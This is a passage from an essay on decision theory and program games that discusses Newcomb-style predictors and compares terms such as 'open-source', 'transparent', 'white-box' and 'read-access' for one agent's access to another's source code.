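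These calculations assume that the player settles q before the predictor acts. Many philosophers think she should take both boxes anyway. *On Functional Decision Theory*, in which a referee explains recommending major revisions to a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the argument for this. By the time she chooses, the money is either in the box or not, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in either case. That argument is about what is rational at the last moment, and it applies equally to all three predictors.

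The calculations also assume that the prediction depends on how she decides. Suppose instead that the predictor looks only at occupation. Because 99% of nurses take only the closed box, it fills the box for every nurse, and it is right about 99% of them. But a nurse finds the million there whatever she decides. If she takes only the closed box with probability q, she averages $1,000,000 + (1 − q) · $1,000, so her best choice is q = 0, which means always taking both boxes.

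This predictor reads minds in the thin sense that applies to Shannon's machine, and it is more accurate than the driver who is right 51% of the time. Yet the driver gives the traveller a reason to be someone who pays, because the driver's judgement changes when the traveller's intentions do. The predictor gives a nurse no reason to leave the $1,000, because its prediction stays the same whatever an individual nurse intends. A nurse who takes both boxes therefore makes what Duclaux and colleagues would call an undetectable deviation, although someone reading her code would detect it.

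### Other words for it

The request for a better term got no answer that stuck, but writers on program games and neighbouring subjects have several.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Telepathic** | Claims of direct thought transfer | That the reader knows private observations and coin flips |
| **Open-source** | Software that anyone may read, change and share | That everyone can read the program, or that the opponent may change it |
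| **Transparent** | Glass, and institutions open to scrutiny | That the reader understands what she sees |
| **White-box** | Software testing by someone who can see the internals | That the reader can also inspect the program's memory as it runs |
| **Read-access** | Permission to open a computer file but not to alter it | That the file is certain to be the program that runs |

Critch and colleagues use the term "open-source", which helps because programmers already know roughly what it means. But the term describes only the program, and an opponent may never read the code.

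"Transparent" is the broadest of these terms, and it comes in degrees, as Gauthier's "translucent" people show. It therefore suits the whole range of access but is too broad to specify having the exact text. The neural network with billions of published numbers is transparent in that anyone can read the numbers, but nearly everyone who looks at them finds it opaque.

"White-box", the opposite of "black-box", describes what a tester can see rather than a relation between two players, so it suits one-way access such as Alice's analysis of Bob's robot. In machine learning, it usually means access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But a user may have given the model private instructions that aren't in the weights, so here too someone who reads the weights may have p without s.

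LaVictoire and colleagues use the term "read-access" to source code. They call such access unusual even among artificial agents, and treat it as the limiting case of the partial information that agents normally have about each other. The term is useful because it means only that someone may open the file. Whether she can follow the code, finish the calculation or predict the coin flip is a separate matter.
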